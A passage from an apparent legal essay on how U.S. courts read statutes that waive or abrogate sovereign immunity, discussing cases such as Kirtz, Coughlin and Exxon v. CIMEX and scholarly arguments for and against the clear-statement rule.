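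The government objected that the chain was too indirect. But its lawyer conceded at oral argument that Congress would have waived immunity if it had copied the whole definition into the liability sections. That concession greatly weakened the objection, because drafters use definitions to avoid copying out the same text each time.

The government also argued that the liability sections would have a use even if agencies kept their immunity, because consumers could still sue private lenders. Gorsuch answered that the Court had never required a provision to do nothing but waive immunity. Such a rule would come close to demanding "magic words", and the Court had said in *Cooper* and other cases that it does not require them.

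The government cited *Atascadero*, but Gorsuch read that decision as showing only that Congress must at least mention the government, which the words "any recipient" had not done. A 1973 decision, *Employees v. Missouri Public Health Department*, was harder to distinguish. Congress had amended the definition of an employer in the wages-and-hours statute to cover some state agencies, but the Court still refused to let their employees sue for overtime. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress had changed only the definition in that statute, whereas in 1996 it had also rewritten the liability sections of the credit statute. He added that the 1973 Court had relied heavily on silence in the legislative history, a method the justices had since abandoned.

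The definition caused problems elsewhere in the Act. It covers state governments, which Congress probably could not expose to these suits under its power over commerce. Read literally, it would also allow the prosecution of a federal agency for obtaining credit information under false pretenses. Gorsuch replied that a lack of power over the states does not make the text unclear, and that "absurdity is not contagious". If necessary, a court could depart from the definition in the criminal section and follow it everywhere else. The National Consumer Law Center thinks the ruling also has implications for consumers who sue federal agencies under other statutes.

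### When a statute only anticipates lawsuits

Congress can write at some length about suits against a government without authorizing any. In 2016 it created a board to supervise Puerto Rico's finances during a debt crisis. The Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, a nonprofit news organization, asked the board for documents, including its members' communications with officials. When the board didn't answer, the Centro sued in federal court under a provision of Puerto Rico's constitution that courts had interpreted to guarantee access to public records.

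The 2016 statute provides that "any action against the Oversight Board" must go to the federal court in Puerto Rico. It postpones the effect of court orders against the board until the litigation ends, protects the board from damages, and bars challenges to its budget decisions. The appeals court inferred that Congress had removed the board's immunity. The inference is natural, because Congress would seem to have had little reason to regulate suits that nobody could bring.

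Kagan, writing for eight justices in *Financial Oversight Board*, replied that people could bring some suits even if the board was generally immune. Federal employment law lets workers sue governments for discrimination, so an employee the board fired because of race would need to know which court to use. The board might also waive its immunity in a particular case. Without the bar on budget challenges, an opponent could have avoided the immunity by suing a board member under *Ex parte Young*. Each provision therefore had a use even if Congress had not generally abrogated the board's immunity.

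The 2016 statute also created no cause of action against the board. The news organization's claim came from Puerto Rico's constitution, so upholding the immunity did not take back anything Congress had granted. Congress had adopted the Bankruptcy Code's express abrogation of immunity for cases restructuring Puerto Rico's debts, which suggested that it had not meant to lift the immunity in other cases.

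The Court assumed, without deciding, that the board had immunity. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he would have decided that question first and ruled against the board. The law professor Ronald Mann predicted in *Justices side with Puerto Rico's financial oversight board in public records dispute* that lower courts would welcome Kagan's framework as a guide.

### "Other foreign or domestic government"

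Five weeks later, the Court considered a statute that expressly removed immunity but did not name the defendant. Brian Coughlin had borrowed $1,100 at high interest from Lendgreen, a business of the Lac du Flambeau Band, a Native American tribe in Wisconsin. He filed for bankruptcy before repaying the loan, and the filing barred his creditors from trying to collect. Coughlin alleged that Lendgreen kept trying to collect, so aggressively that he attempted suicide, and he sought damages for emotional distress.

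Coughlin relied on section 106 of the Bankruptcy Code, as Congress rewrote it after *Nordic Village*. Section 106 applies to any "governmental unit". The Code's definition lists the United States, states, territories, municipalities, foreign states and their agencies, but does not mention tribes, and it ends with the words "other foreign or domestic government".

In *Lac du Flambeau Band of Lake Superior Chippewa Indians v. Coughlin* (2023), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote for seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that the Bankruptcy Code's definition of "governmental unit" covers every government, including tribes. She compared the definition's phrase "foreign or domestic" to "rain or shine", a pair of opposites that leaves nothing out. The rest of the Code supports this reading, because it binds creditors generally but makes exceptions so that governments can collect taxes and enforce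 regulations. If tribes were not governmental units, they would escape enforcement of the Code's rules but also lose its exceptions.

The tribe argued that the final phrase might cover only bodies that are purely foreign or purely domestic, such as an agency that several states create by agreement. On that reading, tribes would fall outside the phrase because they have features of both. Jackson called this reading far-fetched. The Code provides that "or" is not exclusive, and neither the tribe nor the dissent could explain why Congress would have made that distinction.

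Gorsuch, who wrote *Kirtz* eight months later, dissented. He accepted that the majority's reading was plausible, but wrote that "plausible is not the standard". The Constitution lists the tribes separately from foreign nations and from the states when it gives Congress power over commerce, and for almost a century the United States dealt with them by treaty. Chief Justice John Marshall called them "domestic dependent nations" in 1831, which Gorsuch took to mean something between foreign and domestic. The Court had never found that Congress had removed tribal immunity in a statute that did not mention tribes. Gorsuch thought Coughlin's reading was at best as good as the tribe's, and under the clear-statement rule the sovereign keeps its immunity when two readings are equally good.

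Gorsuch's history shows that tribes are unusual governments, but it is weaker evidence that someone drafting a long list of governments would have chosen the list's last, broadest phrase to leave them out. Still, Jackson demanded more of the alternative reading than O'Connor had in *Lane*. O'Connor had not asked the government to show that Congress had a good reason for sparing agencies from damages. In *Coughlin*, Jackson counted the tribe's failure to supply a reason against its interpretation, even though she repeated the rule that any plausible reading preserving immunity must prevail.

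### Exxon and the Cuban state companies

The most disputed recent application of the test concerns foreign governments, whose immunity now rests on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The Act makes foreign states and the companies they own immune from suit in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. A commercial exception covers acts abroad that are connected with business activity and have a direct effect in the United States. An expropriation exception covers property that a state took in violation of international law, if the state company that holds the property does business in the United States.

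Fidel Castro's government seized Exxon's refinery and more than a hundred of its service stations in Cuba in 1960, and two state companies, CUPET and CIMEX, have run them since. In 1969 a federal commission valued Exxon's claim at more than $70 million, but the company had no good way to pursue it in court. In 1996 Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which makes "any person" who traffics in confiscated property liable to the American who owns the claim to it. The Act defines a person to include "any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state", but does not refer to immunity from suit.

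Presidents suspended the right to sue until May 2, 2019, and Exxon sued that day for more than $1 billion. The trial judge held that the 1976 Act applied but that the claim against CIMEX fell within its commercial exception. The appeals court agreed that the Act applied and asked for more fact-finding on the exception. On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* that Exxon needed no exception, because the Helms-Burton Act had removed the Cuban companies' immunity. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion for six justices.

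Kavanaugh took his standard from *Kirtz*, under which a waiver must be "clearly discernible from the sum total" of Congress's work. He first concluded that the Act matched the statute in *Kirtz* in two ways. It created a cause of action, and its definition of a person expressly extended that cause of action to state companies.

He then considered what would happen if plaintiffs also had to satisfy the 1976 Act. Both relevant exceptions require some connection with the United States, usually a commercial one, but the Helms-Burton Act had written into law an embargo on most commerce with Cuba. Plaintiffs could "almost never" meet the exceptions, so the new claim would be largely useless against the Cuban companies. Yet other sections of Helms-Burton refer to actions and claims "against the Cuban Government" and to judgments against its agencies, which suggests that Congress expected such suits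 to succeed.

The Helms-Burton Act's provision on jurisdiction supported the same conclusion. Suits that depend on the 1976 Act come to federal court under a section of the judicial code written for foreign states. The Helms-Burton Act instead treats its suits like "any other action" under the general section for cases arising under federal law. It does borrow the 1976 Act's rules for delivering legal papers to a foreign agency, but Kavanaugh thought this borrowing would have been unnecessary if all of that Act already applied.

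Kavanaugh's last point concerned the president's power to suspend suits. Before 1976, courts had generally followed the State Department's view on whether a foreign government was immune. By letting the president allow or suspend the suits, Congress had in effect restored that system for Cuba. Kavanaugh did not think Congress would have given the president this choice and then had judges dismiss nearly every suit the president allowed.

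### Kagan's dissent

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, argued that the majority had reduced *Kirtz* to a "check, check" formula, satisfied by a cause of action and a government on the list of defendants. She read *Kirtz* as also requiring that the cause of action against the government be inexplicable unless Congress had lifted the immunity. The credit statute met that requirement because no general law sets out exceptions to the federal government's immunity as the 1976 Act does for foreign states. If the Department of Agriculture had kept its immunity, no consumer could ever have used the credit statute's damages claim against it. Exxon, by contrast, could sue the Cuban companies whenever an exception in the 1976 Act applied, and the trial judge had found that one did.

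She added that the claim had plenty of use against private defendants. Congress said in the Act that it wanted to deter foreign investors from profiting from confiscated property, and most suits under it have been against private parties. Its use against private parties also weakened two of Kavanaugh's other points. A reference to the general jurisdiction section is unremarkable if most cases fall under that section anyway, and a power to suspend every suit, including those against private companies, does not look like a rule about immunity.

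Kagan's point about private defendants is hard to reconcile with *Kirtz*. The government argued there that the liability sections would still apply to private lenders even if agencies were immune, and all nine justices, including Kagan, rejected that as a reason to find no waiver. Her point about the exceptions does not conflict with *Kirtz*, because the immunity claimed in that case would have defeated every damages suit against an agency under the sections at issue. The Court therefore did not have to decide what follows when some suits against the sovereign would survive.

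She also relied on how Congress had treated the 1976 Act, which protects foreign states from suit and their property from seizure to pay a judgment. The Helms-Burton Act amended the rules on seizure but not the immunity from suit. An early version of the bill would have added an exception to that immunity for these suits, but Congress dropped the exception after the Justice Department objected. Kavanaugh answered that the early version would also have exposed foreign states themselves to suit, while the final one covered only their agencies and companies. In his view, insisting on the missing exception was another demand for magic words.

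The immunity from seizure may leave Exxon with a judgment it cannot collect. The exceptions to that immunity also require a connection with the United States, and the majority accepted that this requirement might still apply. Kagan therefore doubted that the majority's reading gave plaintiffs a better remedy than hers. Kavanaugh thought a judgment could still be worth having, because the law or the situation in Cuba might change.

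### One invented statute

Suppose Congress passes a law making "any person" who steals an American company's designs liable for damages. The law defines "person" to include any federal agency and any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state, and contains nothing else about governments.

If an Army laboratory stole a design, its immunity would be waived under both versions of the test. The law creates a claim and makes federal agencies defendants, which satisfies the formula that Kagan attributed to the majority. It also satisfies her own version, because an agency that kept its immunity would defeat every damages claim the law allows against it.

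A foreign state-owned phone maker that used a stolen design to take sales from the American company would probably have to face the suit on either view. It would have no immunity under the formula, and although it would keep its immunity under Kagan's version, the commercial exception would probably apply.

The answers differ when a foreign state's research institute copies the design for its own army and sells nothing. The formula would allow the suit. Kagan would dismiss it because the institute's conduct is probably not commercial and the new claim can still be used against foreign defendants like the phone maker. On her version, the same definition lifts the Army laboratory's immunity but not the institute's. This difference follows from asking what the immunity would take away from each claim, though it looks odd. The formula is simpler, but it would allow a general definition to displace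 a detailed statute on foreign immunity.

The majority might not apply the formula alone. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court's precedents find an abrogation whenever Congress expressly applies a cause of action to government agencies, which suggests that the formula is enough. But he also rested his conclusion on four points "taken together", and the invented law has no embargo, no special provision on jurisdiction and no presidential power to suspend suits. He expressly left open whether the Helms-Burton Act lifts the immunity of other countries' state companies, although its definition covers them in the same words. Kagan thought this showed that the formula was not enough, since the question would not be open if two checks were sufficient. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* concludes that the opinion can support either view.

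### Whether the test has loosened since *Lane*

The Court has not announced a looser rule. Lane would probably still lose, because no section expressly made agencies liable for damages in the programs they run themselves. Kirtz had a liability section that applied to a defined list of defendants, including agencies. Kagan's opinion in *Financial Oversight Board* shows that the Court still refuses to infer an abrogation from provisions that merely provide for the possibility of lawsuits.

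*CIMEX* is harder to reconcile with *Lane*. In *Kirtz*, Gorsuch used the phrase "sum total" to explain that Congress may spread a clear statement over several sections, each of which expressly supplied part of the answer. Kavanaugh used the same phrase in *CIMEX*, but his total also included inferences about what Congress must have expected, drawn from the embargo, the jurisdiction section and the president's powers. The Court had refused to rely on such inferences in *Dellmuth*.

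Kavanaugh also never restated the rule that a plausible reading preserving immunity must prevail, though he called it implausible that Congress would both restore the president's old role and keep the 1976 Act in force. But the trial judge, two of the three appeals judges and three justices all thought the two statutes could operate together. Disagreement among judges does not prove that a text is ambiguous, since two appeals courts had sided with the government before the justices ruled unanimously for Kirtz. But here the dissenting reading left the claim fully available against private companies and partly available against state ones. Under the test in *Lane*, that should probably have been enough for the Cuban companies to win, unless the express cause of action settled the matter by itself.

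The justices have not split consistently into strict and lenient camps. Alito, who wrote the strict opinion in *Cooper*, joined Kavanaugh's opinion, and Sotomayor, who dissented in *Cooper*, joined Kagan's.

*Exxon v. CIMEX and the Erosion of Foreign Sovereign Immunity* (Brett and Evans 2026) argues that the decision weakens the clear-statement rule. The paper expects plaintiffs who sue foreign state companies under racketeering and antitrust law to argue that those statutes remove immunity too, but acknowledges that this argument may fail. Courts have a strong reason to reject it, because Kavanaugh wrote in his opinion that the 1976 Act still governs suits under general causes of action, and that only a few federal statutes expressly create a claim against foreign governments or their agencies.

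## The reasons for the rule and the case against it

How strict the rule should be depends on its purpose, which the Supreme Court has seldom explained in cases about the federal government. The government won five of the seven cases on its immunity that the Court decided from 1991 to early 1995. In *Waiving Sovereign Immunity in an Age of Clear Statement Rules*, Nagle (1995), a law professor who had earlier represented the government in environmental cases, found that none of those opinions defended the immunity or explained why it now needed a stricter test. The reasons have to come from older decisions, the Court's cases on the states, and scholars, most of whom dislike the immunity itself. Nagle noted that Antonin Scalia had thought much less of the immunity as a professor than he did as a justice.

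### Protecting the treasury

The most familiar reason for the rule is that damages come out of public funds. In 1941 Oklahoma raised its tax on out-of-state insurers' premiums from two to four percent. Great Northern Life paid under protest and sued the state's insurance commissioner in federal court for a refund, arguing that the tax discriminated in favor of Oklahoma insurers. A state statute allowed such suits in "the court having jurisdiction thereof". In *Great Northern Life Insurance Co. v. Read* (1944), Justice Stanley Reed, writing for six justices of the Supreme Court, held that this phrase meant Oklahoma's own courts. He called financial administration a "vital field" and required a "clear declaration" before finding that a state had submitted its fiscal problems to courts other than its own.

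Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, pointed out that the immunity protected little. Oklahoma had already agreed to refund any tax that a court found illegal, and the collector had to keep the disputed money separate until the suit ended. The company could bring the same claim in a state court, where it "would merely be argued in a different building and before a different judge". The statute also covered county taxes. Counties have no immunity, so a federal court could hear an otherwise identical claim if a county had collected the money.

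Two years later, in *Kennecott Copper Corp. v. State Tax Commission* (available on Justia), the Court restated its reason as a state's right to have its own courts consider such claims first. This explains *Great Northern* better, but it concerns who decides the claim. It saves the treasury money only if state judges are less generous than federal ones.

A constitutional argument for protecting public money relies on the Appropriations Clause, which allows money to be drawn from the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In the leading case, Charles Richmond, a Navy welder, retired in 1981 on a disability annuity because of poor eyesight and then drove a school bus part time. Under the rule at that time, he would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80 percent of the current pay for his old job two years in a row. In 1982 Congress changed the test to any single year. When Richmond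 had a chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the annuity. The specialist told him the old rule and gave him an outdated form that confirmed it. Richmond earned $19,936, which exceeded the limit, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

An appeals court held that the government could not enforce the earnings limit against Richmond after giving him bad advice, under a doctrine called estoppel. The Supreme Court reversed in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Court that Congress had appropriated money only for benefits that the retirement statute provided, and the statute denied these. He warned that if bad advice could bind the Treasury, officials who disliked a limit could evade it by telling people that it did not apply. He also expected endless litigation over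 real and imagined advice, and thought that agencies would respond by giving less advice. Congress could still help people like Richmond. It had passed private laws for some of them, and in 1989 it had changed the Social Security rules to protect claimants who failed to apply because an official misinformed them.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "a red herring". He wrote that Congress appropriates money for whole programs, so a payment stays within the appropriation even if an official has misread the rules on who qualifies.

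Even on Kennedy's view, the Clause gives the unequivocal-expression requirement only modest support. It requires a law that authorizes the payment, and a statute that authorizes damages on its best reading is such a law, even if it is not unmistakable. Congress has also created a standing appropriation, the Judgment Fund, which pays most awards against the government. Kennedy answered that the Fund covers only judgments based on a right to compensation in some statute. That is true, but it leaves open how a court should read the statute, and on that point he only cited the Court's precedents on strict construction. The Clause has no bearing on suits that seek nothing from the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* adds that the Clause does not reach money until someone has deposited it in the Treasury.

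The fiscal argument also fits poorly with how courts have applied the rule. The news organization that sued Puerto Rico's oversight board wanted documents, which would have cost the public very little, yet the Court required the same clarity as it does for damages. Courts read "sue and be sued" clauses broadly, whatever the cost. Nagle observed that the Postal Service, which has such a clause, must pay water pollution penalties from which other federal agencies are immune.

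A defender could reply, roughly as the government did in *Lane*, that nobody knows in advance what a new kind of claim will cost. This is a good reason to be careful about open-ended liability for damages. But it would justify a rule that grew stricter as the possible cost rose, much as the Court in *Irwin* relaxed filing deadlines because the extra exposure was small. Nagle concluded that concern for public money could not by itself support a clear-statement rule.

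### Leaving the decision to Congress

Nagle thought the best defense of sovereign immunity came from Harold Krent, a law professor who based it on the separation of powers in 1992. Judges who award damages against the government are often judging its policies, and elected officials might then change those policies to suit the judges. Without immunity, an outgoing administration could also bind its successors through long-term contracts. Krent added that damages do less good against an agency than against a business. The Judgment Fund usually pays them, so the agency at fault loses no money. Elections, congressional hearings and supervision by the president also already restrain agencies. He concluded that Congress should decide when people may sue the government, because voters can hold Congress accountable and it can investigate the consequences.

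*United States v. Horn* (1994) shows how far this principle can go. A federal prosecutor had committed serious misconduct in a criminal case, and the trial judge ordered the government to pay what the defendants had spent litigating the misconduct. A federal appeals court cancelled the order because Congress had not waived the government's immunity from that kind of payment. Judges have broad power to supervise the lawyers who appear before them, but the appeals court thought that power did not override the immunity.

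Nagle accepted part of Krent's theory but doubted that it justified a special way of reading statutes. Courts have reviewed the acts of the other branches since *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and they regularly order federal agencies to change course. Those orders can disrupt policy at least as much as damages awards. Immunity also leaves people whom the government has wronged without a remedy, and Nagle asked why courts should favor the values it protects over the ones it harms. If Congress is the right body to weigh those values, courts should try to find out how Congress weighed them. A judge who disregards some of the evidence and presumes that immunity wins makes the choice that Krent wanted to reserve for Congress.

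This matters most after Congress has plainly agreed to some suits. A court that reads the waiver too broadly makes the Treasury pay claims Congress never accepted, while a court that reads it too narrowly withholds money Congress meant people to have. Both mistakes override Congress, so the separation of powers alone gives no reason to prefer reading too narrowly. A defender of strict construction has to show that the narrow mistake does less harm or is easier to correct.

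In *Suing the Federal Government* (2003), Vicki Jackson, another law professor, linked the immunity to the independence of the courts. Judges depend on the other branches to carry out their judgments, as Chief Justice Jay had pointed out in *Chisholm*, and they risk their authority if they order payments that Congress will not fund. This helps explain why early judges accepted the immunity, but it is a weaker reason for reading waivers strictly today, because the Judgment Fund pays most awards without a further vote by Congress.

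### The dignity of the states

Abrogation raises a different concern, because one government is removing the protection of another. *Alden v. Maine* (1999) contains the Court's fullest account of what the states stand to lose. Probation officers had sued Maine in federal court for overtime pay under the federal wage law. The court dismissed their suit after *Seminole Tribe*, so they sued again in state court. Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that Congress could not use its Article I powers to subject a state to private suits in its own courts either. He relied on history, as *Hans* had, and on the position of the states in the Union. They had kept part of their sovereignty when they joined, and he thought private suits without their consent were an affront to their dignity. He added that large awards would let judges, rather than a state's elected government, decide how to spend its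 limited funds.

Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, replied that this notion of dignity came from monarchy and did not belong in a republic. The majority had stressed that the federal government could still sue a state on its workers' behalf. Souter doubted that federal lawyers could do so adequately for some 4.7 million state employees.

Some people who want a smaller federal government also dislike the dignity argument. *When State Dignity Trumps Individual Rights* (2002), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that immunity invoked in the name of federalism betrays the Framers' design and reduces personal liberty.

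*Alden* concerned what Congress may do, not how clearly it must write, but a judge who accepts Kennedy's reasoning will want to be sure that Congress meant to override a state's immunity in the cases where it still can. *Quasi-Constitutional Law* (Eskridge and Frickey 1992) sets out the theory behind this approach with some sympathy before attacking it. Judges rarely enforce certain constitutional principles, including federalism, by striking down statutes, because the principles are vague or seem better settled through politics. Judges can still protect those principles by requiring Congress to address them openly in the text. Congress still makes the final decision, since it can pass a clearer statute, but it has to consider the principle first.

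Eskridge and Frickey did not think the theory was coherent. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Court had stopped trying to define a constitutional limit on federal regulation of state governments because it could not find a principled standard and thought the states could defend themselves in national politics. The two professors argued that both reasons count just as much against a clear-statement rule. In 1991 the Court demanded an exceptionally clear text before it would apply a federal age discrimination law to state judges. On the same day, it applied the Voting Rights Act to the election of state judges without mentioning the new rule.

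Eskridge and Frickey also questioned the Court's choice of principles. The scholars who developed the theory had been thinking mainly of individual rights, such as free speech and equal protection, but the Court kept its strictest rules for the structure of government. Eskridge and Frickey thought its decisions tended to favor established private interests over regulation, the states over the nation, and the president over Congress. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, makes the milder criticism that most clear-statement rules protect something in the Constitution, but the Court chooses which few constitutional values to protect this way.

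Nagle defended the theory, but he would allow a clear-statement rule only for a constitutional principle that the courts have deliberately left partly unenforced. He argued that a court may be too unsure of its standards to strike down a statute but sure enough to ask Congress for clearer words, because Congress can respond without amending the Constitution.

State immunity no longer fits that description very well. In the years after Nagle wrote, the Supreme Court enforced it directly in *Seminole Tribe*, *Alden* and *College Savings Bank*, against statutes whose meaning was clear. The drafting rule now matters mainly where Congress has the power to lift the immunity or can offer money in return for a waiver. There it still usefully protects states from losing their immunity by accident. The United States' own immunity is a weaker case, because waiving it takes nothing from another sovereign.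 Eskridge and Frickey noted that *Nordic Village* had applied the reasoning of cases that protected the states to the federal government.

### Making Congress face the question

A drafting rule might still make for better government. If Congress has to put its consent in the text, agencies and the public can see who may sue, and members of Congress have to vote openly on whether the government should pay. Nagle valued this notice and deliberation, but he thought courts could encourage both by giving the text priority and still look beyond it when it is unclear.

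He also asked whether Congress could easily satisfy the rule the first time it dealt with a subject. A clear-statement rule works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statute applies abroad or whether it waives immunity at all. Congress would find it much harder to specify in advance every claim that a waiver should cover, and all seven of the recent cases he studied were about scope.

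Nagle's main evidence was a long dispute over pollution from federal facilities. In 1970 Congress told federal agencies to obey federal, state and local air pollution requirements "to the same extent that any person" must, and it soon adopted similar wording for water. The agencies argued that they had to meet the states' pollution limits but did not need state permits. The Supreme Court agreed in two cases in 1976, partly because Congress had not written "all" before "requirements". Congress included "all" in a new hazardous waste law that same year and revised the air and water laws in 1977, hoping to settle the dispute "once and for all".

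The agencies then argued that even the new wording did not make them liable for civil penalties. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Court ruled that neither the hazardous-waste law nor the Clean Water Act clearly exposed them to penalties meant to punish past violations. Later that year, Congress amended the hazardous-waste law to cover all civil and administrative fines, "punitive or coercive", for isolated, intermittent or continuing violations. Several bills to change the Clean Water Act had failed by the time Nagle wrote.

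The Court asked for clarity and Congress mostly supplied it, which could be called a success. But the courts took more than twenty years to give effect to what Congress said it had wanted all along. Nagle advised taking such claims about earlier intentions with "a grain of salt", though he also doubted that the Congress of 1970 could have written a provision that would have survived *Ohio*, because Congress would have had to foresee a dispute about penalties.

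A case about a rayon plant shows how hard this kind of foresight is. The main federal law on cleaning up toxic sites makes the government liable "in the same manner and to the same extent as any nongovernmental entity". During the Second World War, the government contracted with a private company for rayon to replace rubber, whose supply Japan controlled. About fifty years later, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered FMC Corporation, a former owner of the plant, to clean up the contamination. FMC sued the United States, arguing that the government had been so closely involved that it was an operator of the plant. The government replied that the waiver did not apply because it had been regulating a war economy, which no private company does. The law's drafters probably weren't thinking about that situation. A federal appeals court ruled for FMC in 1994, eight to four. Nagle thought the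 decision was wrong under the Supreme Court's test, because the government's reading was plausible, but that the case was difficult under ordinary principles.

Eskridge and Frickey also doubted that Congress could easily correct the Court. Striking down a statute attracts political criticism, which discourages judges from doing it often. Interpreting a statute narrowly attracts less criticism, so judges may frustrate Congress more often this way than by invalidating statutes. If the president vetoes a bill correcting an interpretation, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. This is a particular problem for federal immunity, since the president's own lawyers have usually asked for the narrow interpretation.

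The rule cannot make drafters deliberate if they do not know about it. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members with drafting responsibilities, from both chambers and a range of committees. The drafters knew and used some of the courts' interpretive rules, were unaware of others, and rejected some that they knew. They also regarded legislative history as an important guide to what a statute means, so a drafter may reasonably think it is enough to explain the scope of a waiver in a committee report. But the rule forbids judges to rely on such history to find a waiver.

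### New rules for old statutes

Courts have applied the rule to statutes written before it existed, when Congress could not have followed it. Stevens in *Lane* and Brennan in *Atascadero* had complained of this in dissent, and Eskridge and Frickey called the practice a "bait and switch". Their main example was *Dellmuth*, the case about private school tuition. They thought the education statute's text and its sponsor's explanation would probably have been enough to expose the states to suit under the precedents of 1975. By their count, Congress needed three statutes and fifteen years to achieve what it probably thought it had done that year.

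A defense of the practice is that courts normally apply their current methods to every statute, and judges would find it cumbersome to work out which method prevailed when each one passed. But Scalia did something like this for two old statutes in *Welch*, so the task is not impossible.

The complaint is also weaker for newer statutes. When Congress wrote the Privacy Act, at issue in *Cooper*, in 1974, it had no warning of the stricter test. But it wrote the present section 106 of the Bankruptcy Code, at issue in *Miller*, two years after *Nordic Village*. By then it knew how the Court would read a waiver, so the trustee in *Miller* could not fairly say that the justices had changed the rules.

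### Drawing out what Congress wants

Einer Elhauge's *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002) defends such rules on grounds that do not depend on whether immunity is valuable. When a court cannot tell what the legislature wants, it could guess, but a wrong guess may last for decades if nobody with influence objects. Elhauge argued that the court should sometimes choose the reading that the legislature is more likely to correct if it is wrong, because this gives the legislature a reason to make its wishes known.

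Congress's record gives this argument some support. Congress passed new statutes after *Atascadero*, *Dellmuth* and *Nordic Village*, after the pollution cases of 1976 and, in part, after *Ohio*. Each time it exposed governments to more suits than the Court had allowed. The rulings did prompt Congress to state a preference, but that preference was repeatedly contrary to the Court's presumption.

Congress's silence is harder to interpret. After *Ohio*, Congress made federal agencies pay penalties for hazardous waste but left their immunity under the Clean Water Act in place. It may have wanted to treat the two kinds of pollution differently, or the water bills may have failed for unrelated reasons. If the legislature does not respond, the court's presumption stays in place and we learn little about what legislators want.

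Elhauge's reasoning may even support the opposite presumption, because governments are unusually good at getting Congress's attention. After FMC won its case about the rayon plant, the Clinton administration proposed a bill that would have exempted the government's wartime activities from the waiver. State and local governments won changes to the federal wage law the same year that *Garcia* subjected them to it. Eskridge and Frickey cite research showing that states are unusually successful at persuading Congress to override decisions against them. A pilot seeking damages for mental anguish, or a cadet seeking two years of lost earnings, has no comparable influence. Courts that want to provoke a response from Congress should probably put the burden of seeking one on the government.

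The present presumption has one advantage here. If courts wrongly make the government pay while Congress is deciding, the Treasury is unlikely to recover the money, which could be a large sum. But plaintiffs whom the courts wrongly turn away may never recover their losses either, since Congress often changes the law only for the future.

Using Elhauge's theory to defend the Court's practice raises another difficulty. The theory applies when a judge has looked at the evidence and still cannot tell what the legislature wants, but the Court applies its rule without considering some of that evidence. In *Nordic Village*, the justices might not have needed a presumption if they had given any weight to the sponsors' statement.

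### Existence and scope

Many of these criticisms apply more to the strict construction of a waiver's scope than to the basic requirement of a waiver. Congress can say in one sentence that people may sue an agency, without predicting every later dispute. That sentence gives the public notice and keeps the decision with Congress. Nagle would then have courts interpret the waiver like other statutes, starting with the text and turning to its history and purpose if the text is unclear.

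Gregory Sisk argued in *Twilight for the Strict Construction of Waivers of Federal Sovereign Immunity* (2014) that the Supreme Court still insisted on a clear waiver but relied less and less on strict construction to decide what the waiver covered. *Richlin*, *Dolan* and *Konan* fit that description, *Miller* fits it only in part, and *Cooper* does not.

Courts would still have to decide which kind of question they faced, and *Lane* shows that this can be difficult. An existing waiver allowed the order reinstating Lane, so a court could view his damages claim as a dispute over how far the government's consent extended, or as a claim that needed a separate waiver and never had one. Under Nagle's approach, a judge who took the first view could consult the history and purpose of the Rehabilitation Act. The second view would probably end the case, as it did in 1996.

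## Who may give up another's legal protection: officials, lawyers and holders of a power of attorney

A legislature can waive a government's immunity by statute, but officials and lawyers deal with claimants and represent the government in court. When one of them gives bad advice or overlooks a defense, a court has to decide whether that binds the government. Private people face a similar problem when a lawyer or relative acts for them.

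### Federal officers and lawyers

Munro, a veteran discharged in 1919, claimed that he was permanently disabled and sued on a government War Risk insurance policy. He had until July 1, 1933, to sue. An assistant United States attorney told Munro's lawyer that serving a summons would meet the deadline and that the complaint could follow. The lawyer served the summons in March 1933 but did not serve the complaint until July 26 or file it with the court until 1936. The government's lawyers answered the suit in 1934 without objecting to its timing, but a year later they asked the court to dismiss it.

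Munro won at trial but lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Munro v. United States* (1938). Despite the government's bad advice and long silence, Justice James McReynolds held that the statute required Munro to file his claim with the clerk by the deadline, and that the district attorney "had no power to waive conditions or limitations imposed by statute".

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in *United States v. Shaw* (1940), although the government had started the dispute. Sydney McLouth had contracted to build nine tugs for a federal shipping corporation, which cancelled the order in 1920. The corporation agreed to take over his contract to buy lumber, but the lumber company was never paid and won a judgment against McLouth. After he died, the United States claimed about $49,000 from his estate for materials he had kept. The estate replied that the government owed it about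 $73,000 for the lumber, and the Michigan courts found that the government owed the difference.

Justice Stanley Reed reversed them. Since 1797 Congress had let people sued by the government set off their own claims, but only up to the amount the government was seeking. So the estate could cancel the government's claim but could not get a judgment for the remaining $24,000. The government's lawyers had chosen the Michigan court, but Reed wrote that "no officer, by his action, can confer jurisdiction".

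An official cannot expose federal money or property to a lawsuit without Congress's permission. The Justice Department's 2001 brief in *Lapides v. Board of Regents of University System of Georgia* bases this rule on the Appropriations Clause, which defeated a retired welder's claim in *OPM v. Richmond*, and on Congress's similar control over federal property.

Government lawyers can still end a suit by settling it, which is different from authorizing one by waiving immunity. The Justice Department's *United States Attorney General Opinion, October 2, 1934* confirmed that they could settle claims when liability or the chance of collecting was uncertain.

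The Justice Department's *Government Agencies are not Subject to Suit, Absent Statutory Waiver of Immunity*, part of a manual for its lawyers, cites *Munro* and advises that no federal representative can waive a jurisdictional condition on a suit. The word "jurisdictional" matters more now than it did in 1938 because, under *Wong* and *Wilkins*, many deadlines for suing the government are not jurisdictional. A government lawyer can ordinarily lose a defense based on such a deadline by failing to raise it in time. A claimant in Munro's position might therefore do better today, but only because Congress has already consented to the suit.

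### When a state's lawyer lacked the power

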